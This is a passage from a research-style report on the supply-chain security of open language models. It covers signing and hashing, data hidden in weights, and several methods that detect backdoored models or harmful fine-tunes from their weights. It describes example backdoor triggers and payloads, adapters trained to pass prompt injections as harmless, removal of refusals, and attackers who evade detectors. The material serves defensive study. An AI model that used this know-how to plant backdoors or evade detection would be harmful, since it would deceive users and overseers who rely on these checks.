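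Kellas and colleagues report that ONNX and SavedModel also permit some operations that an attacker could abuse in particular settings, though they knew of no real attack that had done so as of 2025. People who load safetensors files with a standard library and leave custom code off are not exposed to a graph chosen by the uploader.

### Data hidden in the weights

Researchers have also shown that malware can be hidden in the least significant bits of a model's weights. Flipping the last bit of a 32-bit weight of 0.013, for example, changes it by about a billionth, which makes no practical difference to the model. The last bits of millions of weights can together hold a sizable file.

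The hidden malware cannot run on its own, because the loader treats each weight as a number and the model multiplies by it. A separate program has to collect the right bits, reassemble them and execute the result. That program could be in a pickle file or custom code in the same download, or already be on the machine. An inspector is therefore usually better off looking for the extracting program, which has to exist as code, than for the hidden data.

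A learned backdoor needs no such program, because the model's ordinary multiplications produce the harmful behavior. Rounding the weights to fewer digits destroys data hidden in their last bits, but a learned behavior usually survives because it doesn't depend on those bits.

Comparing the file with the original reveals any hidden data that a third party added. If the uploader trained the model, there is no original to compare with, and the last bits of ordinary weights already look close to random, so data hidden in them can be hard to detect.

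### What a hash or a signature proves

A user can settle many of these questions by checking that a file matches a trusted copy. The standard tool is a cryptographic hash, which turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint (64 characters for the common SHA-256). Changing one bit of the file gives a completely different hash, and finding another file with the same hash is impractical.

A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since the hash was recorded, but not that it was the right file in the first place. If a user records the hash of a malicious file on first downloading it, every later check will succeed. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing is for the bad days*, makes the same point about ordinary software, where developers routinely record the hashes of the packages they use.

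A digital signature links the hash to the developer, who signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. For models, the main standard is OMS, which the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) published in 2025. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) explains that the signer lists the hash of every file in the download and signs the whole list. If the list includes the tokenizer and the configuration, changing either invalidates the signature, just as changing the weights would.

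Publishers often sign only some of the files in a release, such as the weights. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) tested this arrangement and found that it gave no protection against an attack through the template. Signing the entire release and checking the signature when the model runs would have prevented the attack, but open model hubs rarely do this.

Suppose the honest developer of the coding assistant from the first section signs every file, and a stranger then retrains the model to write insecure code and uploads the result. The new weights won't match the developer's signed list, but the stranger can validly sign the altered copy in their own name. Users therefore have to check who signed the files as well as whether the signature is valid.

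Poisoned examples could also get into an honest developer's training data. The developer would then sign the backdoored weights in good faith, and a user who checked the signature against the right name would find that it matched. The signature proves that the files are the ones the developer signed, but not that the training was clean, because its calculation doesn't depend on how the weights were produced.

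Ordinary software has already had such a case in the SolarWinds attack, where backdoored libraries had a valid digital signature, which helped them go unnoticed for months. Pearcy (2025), in *OpenSSF Model Signing for Safer AI Supply Chains*, cites the attack to argue that users need scanning as well as signing. Pearcy was writing for HiddenLayer, which helped develop OMS and sells a model scanner, but the argument is sound as long as the scanner can detect the problem in question.

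### When the signer's identity is stolen

A signature is also trustworthy only if the right person controls the key or account. Nesbitt (2026) points out in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries* that when a registry signs whatever its users upload, a release pushed with a stolen login token gets the same signature as a genuine one.

Sigstore, a signing system that OMS supports, limits the damage from a stolen key by replacing long-lived keys with certificates that last about ten minutes. In November 2026, the security company Chainguard found a flaw that would have let someone with a single stolen login token keep producing valid signatures forever. Chainguard's *No, not RSA-2048* reports that Sigstore's maintainers released fixes on November 22, the day they heard about the flaw.

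### Who signs, and who checks

NVIDIA has signed all of its own models in its NGC catalog since March 2025, according to its *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Google has prototyped automatic signing on its model-sharing site Kaggle. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) reports that the prototype signs each model during upload, using the uploader's account, and records the event in a public log. This would help users distinguish models uploaded by Meta's account from models uploaded by an impostor.

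Fewer people check the signatures. Kliukovkin (2026), in *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving*, examined KServe, a widely used open-source platform for running models on clusters of computers. KServe runs models from ordinary storage or Hugging Face without verifying their signatures, and operators who want that check have to set it up by hand. The added time is not a good reason to skip it, because Kliukovkin found that calculating the hash during the download adds less than 0.1% to the delivery time, although doing it afterward as a separate step can add up to 53%. Kliukovkin has proposed building the check into KServe.

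Signatures are most useful when a file has passed between several parties. A hub may protect its own copies well, but Kalu and Davis (2025) argue in *Why Software Signing (Still) Matters* that this protection does not automatically extend to mirrors, company proxies or re-uploads. A signature can be distributed with the files and works the same way wherever they are hosted.

### Signed weights and the files people run

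Re-uploads of language models are often not exact copies. Many people run quantized models on their own computers. Quantizing a model means rounding its weights to fewer bits (often about four each) to save memory. Someone other than the original developer usually does this, and the quantized file has a different hash from the signed original.

Liu and Tsai (2026), in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run*, write the process roughly as

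Q = T(W, θ, C, M; E)

where Q is the quantized file and W the full-precision weights. θ is the rounding recipe, C the data used to calibrate it, and M the tokenizer, template and other metadata. E is the computing environment, including the compiler and its settings. A signature on W doesn't tell a user which Q to accept. Somebody could check Q by repeating the process and comparing hashes, but only with all the other inputs.

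Liu and Tsai looked at the 200 most-downloaded GGUF repositories on Hugging Face in August 2026, of which 198 qualified. None of the 198 recorded enough information for someone else to reproduce the file exactly. This was partly inevitable because GGUF has no field for the computing environment. The descriptions on the repositories' pages didn't supply the missing information either.

Using only the published information, Liu and Tsai could not reproduce any of the main 4-bit files from four repositories. When they added a missing compiler setting and, for some models, the exact recipe for each table, they reproduced seven of eight files bit for bit on one common type of processor and five of eight on another. They also found a compiler setting that gave identical results on every platform they tested, with almost no loss of quality. The difficulty of reproducing these files is therefore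 mostly a record-keeping problem, which publishers could fix.

An approximate match is weaker evidence because honest quantization on different computers produces slightly different weights. In Liu and Tsai's tests, random tampering with up to about 0.2% of the weights could be indistinguishable from that variation. Their statistical test did not detect a targeted edit.

Even an exact match shows only that the weights were quantized correctly. An attacker can prepare full-precision weights so that correct rounding brings out a harmful behavior, and repeating the quantization would reproduce the harmful file. Anyone testing a model's behavior should therefore test the quantized version they intend to run.

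### Signed training records

Several groups want signatures to cover a model's history too. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, describes three levels of model signing. The basic level protects the files. The next adds signed links between a model and the models it came from, which analysts can partly check against the weights. The most advanced adds structured statements that software can compare with an organization's rules. OpenSSF plans to let OMS signatures include training data sources. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026), a position paper, proposes that organizations refuse to release a model until its training claims have been verified. Sharif has proposed an internet standard that would cover everything from the training data to individual outputs, but the standards body has not adopted it.

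A signed record could include a hash of the training data, which would let an investigator detect if the developer later handed over a cleaned-up version. But the hash would not prove that the developer trained on that dataset and nothing else. Repeating the training to check would take far more computation than repeating a quantization, and would rarely give exactly the same weights. Specialized hardware can sign a statement of which program ran on which inputs, which would be better evidence.

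The dataset could still be poisoned. Sharif's draft cites research in which about 250 poisoned documents were enough to compromise language models of every size tested. A hash of the training data covers the poisoned documents along with the rest, so investigators would still have to find them, but the record would at least give them a definite set of documents to search.

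## What do weight statistics reveal about how a model was trained?

A signature can show who released a model, but not how it was trained. The weights might contain evidence of the training, because training set their values. Several research groups have tried to find that evidence. They collect models whose history they know, compute a list of numerical features from each model's weights, and fit a classifier that separates the backdoored models from the clean ones. A user can then compute the same features for an unfamiliar model and get a score without running it on any text.

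### The TrojAI competitions

TrojAI, the program that Reese and colleagues describe, tested this idea on a large scale. IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced the program in February 2019, started it in 2020 and released the final report in January 2026. Teams submitted detectors in rounds, each with a new set of models to test, such as image classifiers, malware detectors or systems that answer questions about a text.

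A backdoor can leave a simple trace in the weights of an image classifier, which usually ends in a table with one row of weights for each class. Suppose a backdoor makes the classifier label any image containing a yellow sticker as a speed limit sign. The row for that class has to respond to any picture with the sticker, so its weights tend to add up to an unusually large total. A team from the University of California San Diego added up each row and applied a standard test for outliers. A language model that writes free text has no short list of classes to compare, so analysts have to look for fainter traces throughout the network.

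A team from the International Computer Science Institute (ICSI) described each layer by simple statistics, such as the minimum, maximum, average and spread of its weights, and several measures of their overall size. The team then trained standard classifiers, such as random forests, to detect backdoors from combinations of these statistics. Shuffling a network's hidden units doesn't change such statistics, but it would disrupt a detector that compared weights position by position.

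SRI International, a research institute, trained a neural network to learn its own features from raw weights. The design guaranteed the same verdict regardless of how the hidden units were ordered. On models that detect malicious PDF files, the learned features gave an AUC of 0.80, compared with 0.67 for the team's hand-designed features and 0.99 for ICSI's simple statistics in the same round. The method couldn't handle large models, because analyzing ten layers of 1,000 by 1,000 weights took more memory than a 24 GB graphics card has.

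Huster and colleagues, who also published their method separately in 2024, did compare weights position by position. Their detector lays out a model's weights in one long list θ, subtracts the same list θ_ref for a reference model, and computes

s = w · (θ − θ_ref) + b

Here w holds a learned factor for each position, the dot means multiplying matching entries and adding the products, and b is a constant. A higher s means the model looks more like the backdoored examples. Suppose there are three weights, with differences of 0.02, −0.01 and 0 and factors of 50, −30 and 10. If b = −1, then s = 1 + 0.3 + 0 − 1 = 0.3, which the standard logistic formula turns into a probability of 57%.

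Real models have millions of weights, and each round supplied only about 120 to 290 labeled models to learn from. A classifier that used every weight could easily find meaningless patterns. The method therefore keeps the 25 most informative tables and, within them, the 1,000 most informative weights.

Subtracting the reference raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.97 on question-answering models. Most of these models started from published, pretrained weights, so a given position has much the same role in each and can be compared across models. Positions don't correspond this way in models that start from random weights. On one set of image classifiers that started from random weights, the AUC was 0.44, slightly worse than guessing, and sorting each table's weights by size before the comparison raised it to 0.90. But on one set of fine-tuned image models, sorting lowered the AUC from 1.00 to 0.80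 because it discards the positions. An analyst therefore has to know something about a model's origin before choosing the features.

The table gives the AUC by round for ICSI's statistics and for the linear classifier in its basic form. The last column gives the best result Reese and colleagues list for any other method.

| Round | Type of model | Layer statistics | Linear classifier | Best other method |
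|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Object detection | – | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| 11 | Image recognition | – | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| 12 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 13 | Object detection | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.93 |
| 14 | Reinforcement learning | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 15 | Question answering | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| 16 | Reinforcement learning | 0.95 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 17 | Malware detection | 0.99 | – | – |
| 18 | Malware detection | 0.72 | – | – |

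These are strong results for such simple methods, and ICSI's method usually took well under an hour for a whole round. But the results weren't reliably repeated in other rounds, even on the same kind of model. The linear classifier did very well on the object detectors of round 10 but no better than guessing on those of round 13, where another method reached 0.93. ICSI's statistics scored 0.99 in the second malware round and 0.72 in the third.

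The probabilities could also be misleading when the ranking was fairly good. On TrojAI's cross-entropy score, where lower is better, giving every model a 50% probability would score 0.69. ICSI's detector scored 0.97 in round 18, so its probabilities were worse than a constant 50%, even though its ranking of the models was informative.

### Model size and spare capacity

None of the rounds in the table used a large language model. ICSI's experiments may partly explain why Reese and colleagues found weight analysis much less effective on large models. Detection accuracy fell as the models grew, with the dataset and type of trigger held fixed. A backdoor in a small network needs fairly large changes to individual weights, but a large network can produce the same effect from many tiny changes that each look like ordinary variation.

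However, ICSI's comparison doesn't isolate the effect of model size. A larger model yields more features, so the classifier needs more labeled examples to avoid overfitting, and some of the decline may come from having too few. Backdoors also showed more clearly in some architectures than in others.

The difficulty of the model's ordinary task matters too. According to Reese and colleagues, a network that needs all its capacity for its main task has little room for a backdoor, so the backdoor tends to stand out. A big network with an easy task has many weights that hardly matter, and a backdoor can blend in among them. Huster and colleagues also observed that models with spare capacity may hide a backdoor well enough to resist weight analysis altogether, as Khilar (2026) notes in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*. A language model with billions of parameters, fine-tuned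 for one narrow task, fits this description.

### Spectral detectors for LoRA adapters

Much recent work looks at LoRA adapters, which are convenient to analyze because the file contains only what fine-tuning added. LoRA leaves a weight table W unchanged and stores two narrow tables, B and A, whose product is the change ΔW to be added to W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 table, a rank-16 adapter stores 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million.

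Several detectors describe ΔW by its singular values. It is always possible to break a table of numbers into a sum of simple patterns:

ΔW = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each pattern responds to one combination of inputs (v) and shifts the outputs in one direction (u). The singular value σ is the pattern's strength. A rank-16 adapter has at most 16 patterns per table. If a table has three patterns with strengths of 8, 1 and 1, the strongest accounts for 80% of the total, compared with 40% if the strengths are 4, 3 and 3. Entropy, which measures how evenly the strength is spread, is 0.64 in the first case and 1.09 in the second.

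Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, reasoned that one strong pattern might dominate the weight change in a backdoored adapter, because a rule such as "if this word appears, write HACKED" is simple. Their detector computes five statistics, including the concentration and the entropy, for each of the four weight tables in one attention layer (a part of the model that combines information from different words). A simple classifier turns the resulting 20 numbers into a score.

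For each base model, the researchers used 400 benign and 100 backdoored adapters to train the classifier and set its threshold. They then tested it on 50 more of each kind, and it classified them all correctly for all three base models, which had between 2 and 3 billion parameters.

With no false positives among 50 clean adapters, the true false positive rate for a given base model could still be as high as about 6%. The test was also easier because its backdoored adapters had the same two triggers (the string "cf" and the phrase "Important update:") and the same range of poisoning rates as those in the calibration set. The most useful statistic differed between the base models, so someone with a different base model would have to start again with a new labeled collection.

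*PEFTGuard* (Sun, Cong and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier detector that gives a neural network the adapter's weights directly rather than summary statistics. The team built a collection of 13,300 benign and backdoored adapters, and reported accuracy of 99% to 100% with an AUC of 1.0 in its main comparisons. It also reported that the detector worked on attacks, adapter types and ranks that were missing from its training data.

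Pitzalis, Shenaj and colleagues (2026), in *Z-PEFT*, tested that last claim more severely on the same collection. They trained detectors on one of four kinds of backdoor and tested them on another. The triggers were rare words, a fixed sentence, a grammatical structure and a writing style. PEFTGuard's AUC was at least 0.996 when training and testing used the same kind of backdoor, but averaged about 0.82 when the kinds differed, with a range of 0.66 to 0.99. Their own detector, Z-PEFT, which computes singular-value statistics separately for each part of each attention layer, averaged about 0.87 but fell to 0.60 in one combination.

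The detector from Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, which scored perfectly in its own paper, did much worse in this test. Its AUCs were between about 0.37 and 0.64, close to chance, even when the training and test backdoors were of the same kind. The comparison may be unfair, because Pitzalis and colleagues describe a version that computes five statistics in total, not five for each of four tables, and their collection supplies only two of the four tables.

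Z-PEFT's published accuracy figures also need careful interpretation. Pitzalis and colleagues set the threshold using the number of backdoored adapters in the test set. A user with a folder of downloaded adapters doesn't know how many are backdoored.

### From 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters

The clearest failure at a larger size is in Lelle's *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026). Lelle fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 models to recognize prompt injections, which are attempts to smuggle instructions into a model's input. The backdoored versions labeled an attack harmless if it began with a certain citation of an internet standard. For each of an adapter's 196 weight tables, Lelle measured the overall size of the change, scaled for the size of the table. The adapter's score was the standard deviation of these 196 numbers, which shows how unevenly the fine-tuning changed the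 model.

On the 1.5-billion-parameter model, 4 clean adapters scored between 1.024 and 1.052 (in units of 0.0001) and 30 backdoored ones between 1.062 and 1.119. The AUC was 1.00, although the gap between the groups was only about 1% of the score. On the 7-billion-parameter model, 4 clean adapters scored between 0.578 and 0.632 and 19 backdoored ones between 0.573 and 0.642, and the AUC fell to 0.65. Lelle tried 19 such statistics. The best reached an AUC of 0.70 and caught 9 of the 19 backdoored adapters with no false positives.

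Lelle traced the failure to the random seed, which determines an adapter's starting weights and the order of its training examples. The average shift from poisoning was about four times the ordinary variation between clean adapters on the smaller model, but about a quarter of the ordinary variation on the larger, 7-billion-parameter model. At the larger size, the statistic was better at identifying the seed than at identifying a backdoor. All the adapters with one seed scored between 0.573 and 0.600, and all those with another scored between 0.614 and 0.638, however many poisoned examples they were trained on.

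With only four clean adapters, replacing one could change the AUC on the larger model by up to 0.25. Lelle also repeated the experiment on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, where the original statistic scored 0.56 and a few others scored 1.00. But that test had only three clean and three backdoored adapters, and a meaningless statistic would separate groups that small perfectly about one time in ten.

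Khilar cites results for two different detectors in the same paragraph. The detector of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues needed 400 benign and 100 backdoored adapters, and the fall from 1.00 to 0.65 was for Lelle's single statistic. Despite that fall, adapters for a 7-billion-parameter model can carry a readable trace. In tests by Pitzalis and colleagues on a Llama 2 model of that size, PEFTGuard was almost perfect when the backdoors were of a familiar kind. A classifier trained on many labeled examples of a particular attack can find traces that one summary number misses.

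The two papers also disagree about which statistics best reveal a backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues found that the overall size of the weight change was among the weakest clues and its concentration among the stronger ones. Lelle found that size was the best clue and that most measures of concentration did little better than guessing, and rejected the idea that a backdoor appears as one dominant pattern. The choice of clean adapters may explain the disagreement. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues drew theirs from eight datasets, so the weight changes would differ in size even without a backdoor. Lelle's all came from one dataset, so a size difference of 1% could be detected.

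### Weak backdoors

Lelle's results also show, surprisingly, that an adapter can score high even when its backdoor doesn't work. On the smaller model, adding 5 poisoned training examples gave an attack success rate of 0%, and adding 10 gave 1.7%, no higher than for a clean adapter. Yet these two adapters scored 1.101 and 1.113, well above the clean range and higher than the average for adapters trained with 20 poisoned examples, whose backdoors usually worked.

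The score evidently reflected the training data rather than the adapter's behavior. It is unclear whether it reflected poison in particular, because the clean adapters had trained only on the original examples, so the comparison can't distinguish poisoned additions from any other small change to the dataset. An investigator might find it useful to learn of a failed attempt to plant a backdoor, but the score would mislead a user who wants to know whether the adapter is dangerous.

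Weak poisoning can also make the evidence harder to interpret. In one Llama layer, Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues checked whether the strongest pattern pointed toward the payload word. The word ranked about fifth on average in a list of 20 candidates when 5% of the training data was poisoned, but it was usually missing from the list when only 1% was. Their classifier still caught the adapters with 1% poisoning, but it used the weight statistics alone, without the payload word as confirmation.

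### Signs of harmful fine-tuning

A fine-tune can be harmful without a trigger, for example if someone trains a model to comply with dangerous requests. *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents TRACE, a method that looks for this kind of training in the weight difference between a fine-tune and its base model.

TRACE needs a few reference fine-tunes of the same base model. Some of them learned to comply with harmful requests, some learned to refuse them, and some learned ordinary tasks such as mathematics and coding. The method averages the weight differences of the harmful group to get a typical harmful change, μ_C, and combines the averages of the other two groups into a typical harmless change, μ_N. It then finds the mixture of the two that comes closest to the suspect's weight difference:

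ΔW ≈ γ_C μ_C + γ_N μ_N

The score is the harmful share, γ_C / (γ_C + γ_N), where γ_C and γ_N are the amounts of the harmful and harmless changes used in the best fit. Neither amount can be negative. If the best fit uses 0.3 of the harmful change and 0.9 of the harmless one, the score is 0.3 / 1.2 = 0.25. This doesn't mean that a quarter of the training examples were harmful, because the scale varies with the base model and the training settings.

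The order of the scores is much more stable. Bao and colleagues fine-tuned four base models with 7 to 8 billion parameters to produce 760 versions, trained on data with 0% to 100% harmful examples. The score rose as the harmful share increased, with rank correlations of about 0.99 (1 would mean identical order). The pattern also held for models with up to 32 billion parameters.

The researchers tested whether the score reflects only the presence of harmful requests in the training data, which would make it also flag a developer who was teaching the model to refuse them. They trained pairs of models on the same requests in the same order with the same random seed, and changed only whether the answers complied or refused. TRACE distinguished the complying models from the refusing ones with an AUC of 0.99, compared with 0.74 for a much simpler measure, the overall size of the weight difference.

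In the other tests on harmful fine-tuning, TRACE's AUC ranged from 0.91 to 1.00, including on datasets not used to build the references. Across 300 models, standard jailbreak attacks succeeded more often on those with higher TRACE scores, with rank correlations between 0.72 and 0.93 depending on the base model. TRACE also requires much less setup than the spectral detectors, since four to eight reference fine-tunes of each kind gave nearly the accuracy of the full set of 16.

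TRACE's AUC was only 0.23 on backdoored models, which Bao and colleagues trained to write toxic answers when an odd string appeared. An AUC this far below 0.5 means the backdoored models tended to score as less harmful than the clean ones. Reversing the score would have given 0.77, so the weights did contain some evidence of the backdoor, but nobody could have known in advance whether a high or a low score indicated one.

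The researchers then added 24 backdoored references for each base model, made with the same trigger and payload as the test models. The average AUC rose to 0.72, but it ranged from 0.56 on OLMo to 0.99 on Qwen. The conditions were also favorable, because a real user wouldn't have two dozen examples of the backdoor they were looking for.

The difference between 0.99 and 0.23 probably comes largely from what the training changed. Learning to comply with harmful requests changes a model's responses to a whole class of ordinary prompts. A backdoor leaves the responses to almost all prompts unchanged, so the references for harmless training match the model reasonably well.

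### Removed refusals

A model can be made to stop refusing without training it on harmful answers. Khilar mentions work by Arditi and colleagues (2024), who found that refusal in chat models depends largely on one internal direction, and that removing this direction suppresses refusal. People publish models edited this way, and the edit can be made without any harmful examples.

TRACE's results may not apply to these models, because all its references and test models came from supervised fine-tuning (training on example answers). Bao and colleagues leave reinforcement learning and multi-stage training for future work. A low TRACE score is therefore weak evidence that a model still refuses dangerous requests. But missing refusals, unlike a backdoor, don't depend on a secret trigger, so a user can check for them by sending the model such requests.

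### Identifying a model's ancestor

Weight statistics are better at revealing which base model a fine-tune came from than whether it has a backdoor. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues compared five averaged statistics for 2,104 adapters of Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. The base model influenced these statistics most, and whether an adapter had a backdoor made a smaller difference. Adapters for the same base model had an average similarity of 0.32 on a scale from −1 to 1, while those for different base models averaged −0.15.

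An analyst who has a complete model and its suspected base can compare their weights directly. Fine-tuning usually changes most weights only slightly, so a model's weights remain close to those of its base, while models that started from different random weights show no such similarity. Someone could try to hide a model's origin by shuffling its hidden units, but as the SRI team pointed out, this doesn't change the singular values, so an analyst can still compare those.

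Several of the other methods in this section subtract a base model's weights, so their results mean little if the wrong base model is used. Knowing a model's ancestry helps avoid that mistake, and it can also expose a false claim about where the model came from. But it can't show that a model has no backdoor, because a clean fine-tune and a backdoored one can have the same ancestor.

### What a high score supports

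A high score from a spectral detector means that an adapter's statistics are closer to those of the backdoored adapters in a reference collection than to those of the clean ones. This can be evidence about how the adapter was made if the collection used the same base model and similar training settings. For example, Lelle's threshold for adapters of rank 16 missed every backdoored adapter of rank 8 and flagged every clean one of rank 32. An adapter's rank is listed in its configuration file, but the random seed and training data behind a stranger's adapter are not easy to look up.

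A low score is less informative when the collection covers few kinds of backdoor, because an unfamiliar kind may look more like the clean examples than the backdoored ones. It is also weak evidence that a model is clean if the attacker knows how the detector works. Sun and colleagues report that PEFTGuard withstood five attempts to fool it, such as adding random noise. But Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues assumed an attacker who does not try to evade their detector, and they describe robustness to evasion as an open problem.

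Even when an alarm is correct, the score doesn't identify the trigger or the payload, so the user can't filter the trigger out of prompts or judge how much harm the payload would do. Reese and colleagues also note that a probability can't prove that somebody tampered with a model. They suggest using weight analysis to screen many models quickly and then running a trigger search on the suspicious ones.

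A detector that returns only a score also can't distinguish a requested change from a malicious one, because it has no information about the request. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (Bulut, 2026) gives the example of a company that asks a supplier to update a coding model because its internal web services have moved to a new domain. The updated model sends requests to different addresses, as a malicious one might, but the company wanted the change. A reviewer needs a description of the change in words to compare it with the request, and both Bulut and Khilar have tried to get one from the weight difference.

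## Can comparing a fine-tuned model with its base reveal a backdoor?

An analyst who knows which base model a fine-tune came from can subtract one from the other and look only at what the fine-tuning changed. For each weight table, the weight difference is

ΔW = W − W_ref

where W is the table in the suspect model and W_ref is the same table in a model that the analyst trusts, either the base model or a clean fine-tune of it. If a weight is 0.013 in the trusted model and 0.015 in the suspect one, its entry in ΔW is 0.002.

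A reader can learn no more from that entry alone than from the original weight. In November 2026, Khilar and Bulut published two methods for describing ΔW in words.

A weight table W turns an input x into an output Wx, so fine-tuning that changes the table by ΔW changes the output for the same input by ΔWx. Khilar looked for the trigger among the inputs that make this change unusually large, and Bulut looked for the payload among the outputs that the change favors.

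### From weight changes to words

A language model converts between tokens and vectors (lists of numbers) at both ends. At the input, it looks up a stored vector for each token. Each layer then adds something to that vector, depending on the surrounding text. At the output, the model compares the final vector h with a stored vector e_t for every token t in its vocabulary:

score of t = e_t · h

The higher a token's score, the more likely the model is to write it next. Suppose the vectors had two entries instead of the usual hundreds or thousands. If h is (2, −1), the vector for "invalid" is (3, −1) and the vector for "test" is (0, 2), then "invalid" scores 2 × 3 + (−1) × (−1) = 7 and "test" scores 2 × 0 + (−1) × 2 = −2, so the model is much more likely to write "invalid".

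An analyst can replace h with any vector of the right length, including one that comes from ΔW. If fine-tuning makes the last layer add an extra (0.2, −0.1) at some point in the text, the score of "invalid" rises by 0.7 and the score of "test" falls by 0.2, so a person can interpret the change. For earlier layers this interpretation is only approximate, because later layers may transform the vector before it reaches the output.

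In a large vocabulary, some tokens will score high by chance. Bulut therefore measures each score in standard deviations from the average over all 262,144 tokens in the model's vocabulary. Even for a random vector, the top token scores about 4.7 standard deviations above average, so a top score of 5 is not unusual.

### Finding the trigger from the input side

Khilar trained small models to answer questions about capital cities. The questions often included a wrong suggestion, such as "What is the capital of Peru? I think the answer is Quito." Clean and backdoored models both answered Lima, but a backdoored model repeated the wrong suggestion if the question began with "Quartz ledger:". Khilar tried to find that phrase in the weights without running the suspect model.

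The idea is that a model can only react to a phrase if some of its layers respond to the phrase's tokens, and that training probably changed the early layers to do so. For each token k and each early layer l, the method takes the vector x_l[k] that represents the token when it reaches that layer. It multiplies this vector by the changes in the tables that receive it and measures the length of the result:

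σ_l(k) = average of ‖ΔW x_l[k]‖ over those tables

The vectors x_l[k] come from the base model, which the analyst already trusts. Khilar ran that model on each token after a few neutral openings such as "In the year". The run takes less than 15 minutes on one graphics card for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the analyst can reuse the vectors for every fine-tune of the same base.

Ranking tokens by σ often fails, because some tokens get high scores in every fine-tune of a given base model. When Khilar compared the raw scores for two unrelated clean fine-tunes, their correlation was 0.78, where 1 would be perfect agreement. The raw score therefore mostly reflects the base model, and not what a particular fine-tune learned. To correct for this, the method compares each token with its own normal range:

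z_l(k) = (σ_l(k) − μ(k)) / s(k)

Here μ(k) and s(k) are the mean and standard deviation of the token's score in comparisons between clean fine-tunes. Suppose "capital" has a raw score of 9, and its scores among clean fine-tunes have a mean of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4. Its standardized score is then only 0.5. If "ledger" has a raw score of 3, with a clean mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.2, its standardized score is 10, so it now ranks far above "capital".

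The method keeps each token's highest score across the scanned layers and returns the top token that consists of at least three letters. For the "Quartz ledger:" backdoor, it returned "ledger" out of 49,152 candidates. An analyst could then search for the rest of the phrase by running the model on likely phrases that contain the word.

An analyst needs about six clean fine-tunes of the same base model and no backdoored ones. The clean fine-tunes don't have to share the suspect model's task. This requires much less than the method of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues, which needed a labeled collection of adapters.

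Standardizing the scores seems to matter a great deal for some models and less for others. On three SmolLM2 models, raw scores found no triggers and standardized scores found all three. In an earlier comparison in the same paper, raw scores found a trigger token in 11 of 12 SmolLM2 models and all three Qwen models, but in none of the three GPT-2 or three Pythia models. Khilar writes that the method recovers nothing without standardizing, which matches only some of these results.

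### Fourteen out of fourteen

Khilar wrote down the method before making new trigger phrases to test it on. The method identified a token from the trigger in 14 of 14 backdoored models, eight based on SmolLM2 (360 million parameters) and six on GPT-2-medium (355 million). It also succeeded on six Qwen models with 0.5 billion parameters, which Khilar reports separately because they had learned the capital-city task poorly.

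The 14 models had only six different triggers between them, and Khilar had already used the two GPT-2 triggers when deciding which layers to scan. Even if all 14 tests were independent, a method that failed one time in six would have about an 8% chance of passing them all.

The choice of phrases also made the test somewhat easier than it looks. Khilar included decoys, such as "Quartz tally:" and "Basalt ledger:", which shared a word with the trigger but came with honest answers. The trigger and five decoys appeared about equally often in each model's training data. "Quartz" and "ledger" were each in three of these six phrases, while words such as "tally" and "Basalt" were in only one, so a method that looked for the most common unusual word in the data would also tend to name part of the trigger.

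One of Khilar's control experiments, which used the trigger "Zenith protocol:", suggests that word frequency explains part of the trace but not all of it. By raw score, "protocol" ranked 18,686th in an ordinary clean fine-tune, 107th in an "honest twin" (a control that apparently saw the same phrases but only honest answers), and between first and fifth in the backdoored models. A legitimate fine-tune that repeats an unusual heading or product name might therefore produce a strong trace too.

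Khilar also used the highest standardized score as a general alarm for backdoors. At first it wrongly flagged two of six clean models, both trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate. Rescaling each weight difference to a typical size eliminated these false positives, and the method still detected every backdoored model in that test. But with only six clean models, the actual false positive rate could be as high as about 39%.

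### A trace of training

To test whether the scanned weights caused the backdoor, Khilar reset all of them to their base-model values. The attack still succeeded 97% of the time. So the method detects a mark that training left in the early layers, which correlates with the trigger, but the backdoor can work without it.

The trace a backdoor leaves in the weights can also remain after the backdoor stops working. One Qwen model lost its backdoor during a later experiment, but the method still identified its trigger. Lelle similarly found high scores in adapters whose backdoors didn't work.

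The recovered word is still useful because a user can filter it out of prompts. When Khilar did this for six backdoored models, the average attack success rate fell from 100% to 5%. In a larger set of models, an extra round of ordinary fine-tuning on clean data barely helped, and the average rate was still 99%.

Khilar then tested informed attackers, and two of them defeated the method. Against one, it recovered none of the triggers in 16 models. Against the other, who knew the formula, recovery fell from two of two models to zero of two at each of four settings, while the backdoors still worked every time and ordinary accuracy didn't change. In those eight models, the trigger still ranked first in at least one part of the network, but no longer overall. Reporting several candidates might have included the trigger, but Khilar hasn't measured how many false alarms that would cause. Against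 some simpler attempts at evasion, the method still recovered the trigger in 12 of 14 and 10 of 12 models.

Nobody knows whether the method works on models of the size people normally download. All the main tests used models with at most 0.5 billion parameters. In three Qwen models with 1.5 billion parameters, "protocol" ranked between 370th and 666th by raw score, and Khilar didn't compute the standardized scores. The method also reports only words, so it would miss a trigger such as the year 2024. All the backdoors tested came from training on poisoned examples, whereas the known theorems on undetectable backdoors concern attackers who construct the weights themselves.

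### Reviewing an update from one page

Bulut's method is for a customer who has commissioned a change to a model and wants to know whether the supplier changed anything else. The customer has the base model, the supplier's fine-tune and a brief. In the main experiment, the brief was to make the model write better code for web requests without changing where the requests go.

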